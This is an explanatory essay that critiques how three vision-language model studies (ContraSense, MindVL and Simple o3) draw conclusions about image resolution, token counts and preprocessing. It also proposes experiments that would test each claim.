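1. Did the weights change? A retraining study has a training run for each image size. If the paper names one checkpoint and several sizes, it reports a resize.
2. What did preprocessing do? The reader needs the internal image size, tiling and token count at each setting.
3. Was each size in the training range? For a fine-tuned model, this means the range in fine-tuning as well as the range in the original training.
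4. What else changed? Common candidates are the data, the sequence length, the learning rate and the way the scoring program reads answers.
5. Does the conclusion concern a model, a recipe or a mechanism? The earlier table of claims lists the experiment that each kind needs.

The second question can make the later ones unnecessary, because comparing two settings can't show an effect of resolution if both gave the model the same input. The fifth question comes last because the other answers determine how much one can conclude.

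### A steadier score at 64 pixels

Lin and colleagues, the team that replaced pictures with noise, also tested how scores on their benchmark, ContraSense, changed with image size. ContraSense contains generated pictures of impossible or unlikely scenes, such as a cat towering over city buildings. Each picture is 1,024 pixels square and comes with six multiple-choice questions.

Lin and colleagues shrank the pictures in steps and tested three released models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 54.02 percent at full size to 8.68 percent at 64 by 64 pixels. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision started at 37.55 percent and declined more gradually, while GPT-4.1 started at 60.03 percent and stayed almost level. They attribute Llama's steadier score to training on images of one size, which they say taught it to extract stable features at that scale. They don't specify the size, giving only 224 or 448 pixels as examples.

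This is a resize because no weights changed, but the models received the same small file in different forms. By Kimhi and colleagues' formula, Qwen's visual tokens fall from 1,369 to 9, a loss of about 99 percent, unless a minimum-size setting enlarges the file first. Qwen therefore lost both detail and tokens, while Llama lost only detail if its input size is fixed. Saving Llama's preprocessing output in a repeat test would help check this, because a model that tiles images could also give a small file fewer tokens.

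Even without that difference, Lin and colleagues' explanation has a problem. They suggest that GPT-4.1 stayed steady because it was trained on images of many sizes, but Qwen was also trained on many sizes, and it lost the most. A comparison of three models that also differ in their encoders, language models and data can't show that training on one size and training on many both cause stability.

The scoring rule also exaggerates the contrast. A picture counts only if the model answers all six questions about it correctly. The 4,698 questions cover 783 pictures, and Qwen's scores of 54.02 and 8.68 percent correspond to 423 and 68 of them. If the six questions were equally difficult and the answers independent, that drop would correspond to a fall from about 90 to 67 percent on individual questions. Qwen also had more points to lose because it started higher. Its loss of 45.34 points is more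 than Llama's starting score.

Some of Qwen's loss might come from how its replies are scored rather than from wrong answers about the picture. The scoring program looks for a letter from A to E that stands alone, and records A if it finds none. It could therefore record A for a reply that the picture was too small to make out, or for one that began "A blurry scene". Counting such replies at each image size would show whether they contribute to the loss.

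The data support the conclusion that Qwen2.5-VL, with its preprocessing as configured, handles 64-pixel files much worse than Llama does on this benchmark. This result is useful to someone who has only thumbnails and must choose between the two models, but it doesn't show that fixed-size training makes a model robust.

The first test to run, and the easiest, is to enlarge the 64-pixel files to 1,024 pixels and give them to Qwen. This restores the token count without restoring any detail. If Qwen's score then declines as gently as Llama's, the difference between the models is mostly due to preprocessing rather than training.

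If the gap remains, supporting the stronger claim requires training. The experiment that needs the least compute would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same pictures, one always at 448 pixels and the other at a range of sizes. Both would then be tested on the same 64-pixel files enlarged to 448. If the fixed-size copy's score fell less, and did so across several seeds, that would support the claim for that training recipe.

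### MindVL's search for the best test size

Chen and colleagues looked for the image sizes at which MindVL performed best. They tested 24 combinations of four minimum and six maximum sizes, enlarging images below the minimum and shrinking images above the maximum. The minimums were 4, 16, 32 and 64 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. They explain the results on OCRBench, a test of reading text, as follows.

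| Minimum tokens | Side of a square image at the minimum | Score on OCRBench | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 px | Lower | Very small images are off-distribution for reading text |
| 16 or 32 | 112 or 158 px | Higher | |
| 64 | 224 px | Lower | Enlargement blurs the image |

The search changes no weights and enlargement adds no detail, so the gain from a higher minimum must come from how the model handles the image. The model may be unfamiliar with very small images, but it may also benefit from having more tokens per image. For example, a picture of an eight-letter word that is 112 pixels wide and 28 high becomes 4 tokens, so each token has to represent two letters. Enlarged to about 32 tokens, the picture has four tokens per letter. The encoder can preserve only so much detail in one token, so the model might read the larger version better even if tiny images had been common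 in training.

The decline at 64 tokens is also hard to interpret. Raising the minimum from 32 to 64 enlarges the smallest images further, but it also enlarges every previously unchanged image that had between 32 and 64 tokens. The average doesn't show which group got worse. Blur is also unfamiliar input if the model learned mainly from sharp text, so the two explanations overlap.

On MME, a test of general visual skills, shrinking large images improved the score significantly. This is better evidence that the model handles some sizes poorly, since the smaller images contained less detail. It still doesn't identify the cause, because shrinking an image shortens the input by reducing the number of tokens and also changes the size of objects relative to each token.

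The training range is unusually hard to define here. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions with different limits and averaged their weights to make the final model, so the averaged weights have no training run of their own. The three versions also differ in sequence length:

| Version | Maximum image tokens | Sequence length | Room for text beside the largest image | DocVQA | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
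| 2K | 1,280 | 2,048 | 768 | 94.2 | 79.6 |
| 4K | 3,072 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 94.5 | 79.8 |
| 8K | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 94.6 | 79.9 |
| Averaged | | | | 94.7 | 81.1 |

Scores on both document benchmarks rise with the image limit in the first three rows, which look like a small retraining study. But the room for text also rises, and the differences in score are small enough to be noise. Averaging the weights improved the InfoVQA score more than raising the image limit did.

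Chen and colleagues conclude that averaging makes the model more robust to changes in image size. Across the settings they searched, the averaged model had higher best, median and worst scores than the three versions on OCRBench, DocVQA and InfoVQA. A model that was simply better at every size would produce the same pattern. The gap between the averaged model's best and worst scores would have to shrink to support the claim of greater robustness.

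Searching for the best image size can also inflate a model's score if the search uses the test questions. Suppose 24 settings are equally good, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best score will be, on average, about 0.6 points above the mean. Real settings share the same questions and weights, so the advantage should be smaller. But MindVL-8B leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B by only 0.1 points on average over six benchmarks, 86.5 to 86.4. If its published scores come from the best setting on each benchmark, the search alone could account for that lead. Choosing the setting on separate validation images would rule out this explanation.

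At most, the search shows that MindVL, with these weights, scores higher on OCRBench when preprocessing enlarges the smallest images to 16 or 32 tokens than when the minimum is 4 or 64. That is a sensible reason to change the minimum.

To support the off-distribution explanation, Chen and colleagues could first count how many of their training images had fewer than 16 tokens, which takes no model runs. They could then place the small test images on a blank 32-token canvas without enlarging the letters. If this recovered most of the gain, the tiny grid was the problem. If only enlargement helped, the letters were probably too small within each token.

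The blur explanation needs a different test. An experimenter could render the same words sharply at 32 and at 64 tokens, then enlarge a copy of the 32-token image to 64. If the sharp 64-token image scored well and the enlarged one scored badly, blur would be the likely cause. If both scored badly, the problem would be the 64-token size.

### Simple o3 and the cost of extra tokens

The third claim is about a mechanism. In *Simple o3*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to inspect an image in several steps. At each step, the model can crop the image, enlarge the whole image or look at the original again, and the resulting picture is added to its input as more visual tokens. They tested the fine-tuned model with images capped at 256, 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, or about 448, 1,267 and 3,584 pixels per side for a square image.

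CharXiv contains reasoning questions about scientific charts. HR-Bench 4K and V* contain questions about small details in large photographs. The MME score covers only that benchmark's reasoning tasks and is on a larger scale than the percentages in the other rows.

| Benchmark | Low limit | Medium limit | High limit | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, reasoning | 699.2 | 702.1 | 702.1 | 0 |
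| CharXiv | 32.4 | 41.8 | 40.1 | −1.7 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 56.9 | 69.3 | 76.2 | +6.9 |
| V* | 61.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 | +12.4 |
| HallusionBench | 41.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |
| InfoVQA | 62.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 | +0.6 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop on CharXiv may come from the large number of visual tokens, which could disrupt the model's attention and keep it from focusing on the important regions. They present this only as a possibility, so citing it as an established cause would overstate their claim.

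The weights stayed the same in all three tests, but the settings are upper limits, so raising one has no direct effect on an image already below it. A chart of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for example, takes about 1,300 tokens under both the medium and the high limit. MME's scores may be identical because few of its images exceeded the medium limit. If so, they don't show whether more resolution would help.

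A higher token limit can still affect a small chart through the model's tools. If the chart takes 1,000 tokens and the model doubles its width and height, the enlarged copy needs 4,000. The high limit allows that, but the medium limit would cut the copy to 2,048 if it also applies to images from the tools. The model may also choose different steps after seeing the image at another size, so a difference in the final score can come from the first image, later images or the choice of steps.

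Fine-tuning allowed at most 1,024 tokens per image and 8,192 per sequence, so neither the medium nor the high limit matches it. One image at the high limit has twice as many tokens as the longest fine-tuning sequence. Wang and colleagues say the model generalises well to larger images despite training mainly on small ones. But they kept Qwen's image encoder frozen and started from a language model that could already process larger images, so part of that ability probably came from the original training.

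The other benchmarks complicate the attention explanation but don't rule it out. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels takes about 10,600 tokens under the high limit, yet scores on HR-Bench 4K and V* improved. The extra detail may have outweighed some harm to attention on those tests. Wang and colleagues also found that training the model to look at the original image again raised its CharXiv score from 37.6 to 39.0, which they attribute to the additional visual tokens. Extra tokens could help in one case and hurt in the other, but predicting which would require a more specific account of attention.

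The drop of 1.7 points is also small enough that it could be chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, it means 17 fewer correct answers. If a tenth of the answers changed at random between the two settings, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about one point. Wang and colleagues also tried no limit between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, so their results can't show where a decline begins. MindVL did best on DocVQA and InfoVQA with limits in that gap, from 2,560 to 3,072 tokens.

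The data support the conclusion that raising the limit from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens helps this fine-tuned model find small details in large photographs but brings no measurable benefit on CharXiv, so someone who deploys the model could reasonably choose the limit by task.

The easiest next step is to split the questions in the saved CharXiv runs by whether their visual tokens differed between the two limits, then compare the scores within each group. If the drop also appears among questions with identical inputs, it is noise. If it appears only where the tokens differed, the experimenter can pad the medium-limit images with blank space until they have as many tokens as the high-limit ones. A similar drop would show that extra tokens can lower the score even when the chart is unchanged.

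That would still leave attention as one explanation among several. To test it, the experimenter would take questions that the model answered correctly at the medium limit but wrongly at the high one, and block attention to the tokens outside the relevant part of the chart. If this restored the correct answers, and blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens didn't, the irrelevant tokens were interfering with the answers, at least with these weights.
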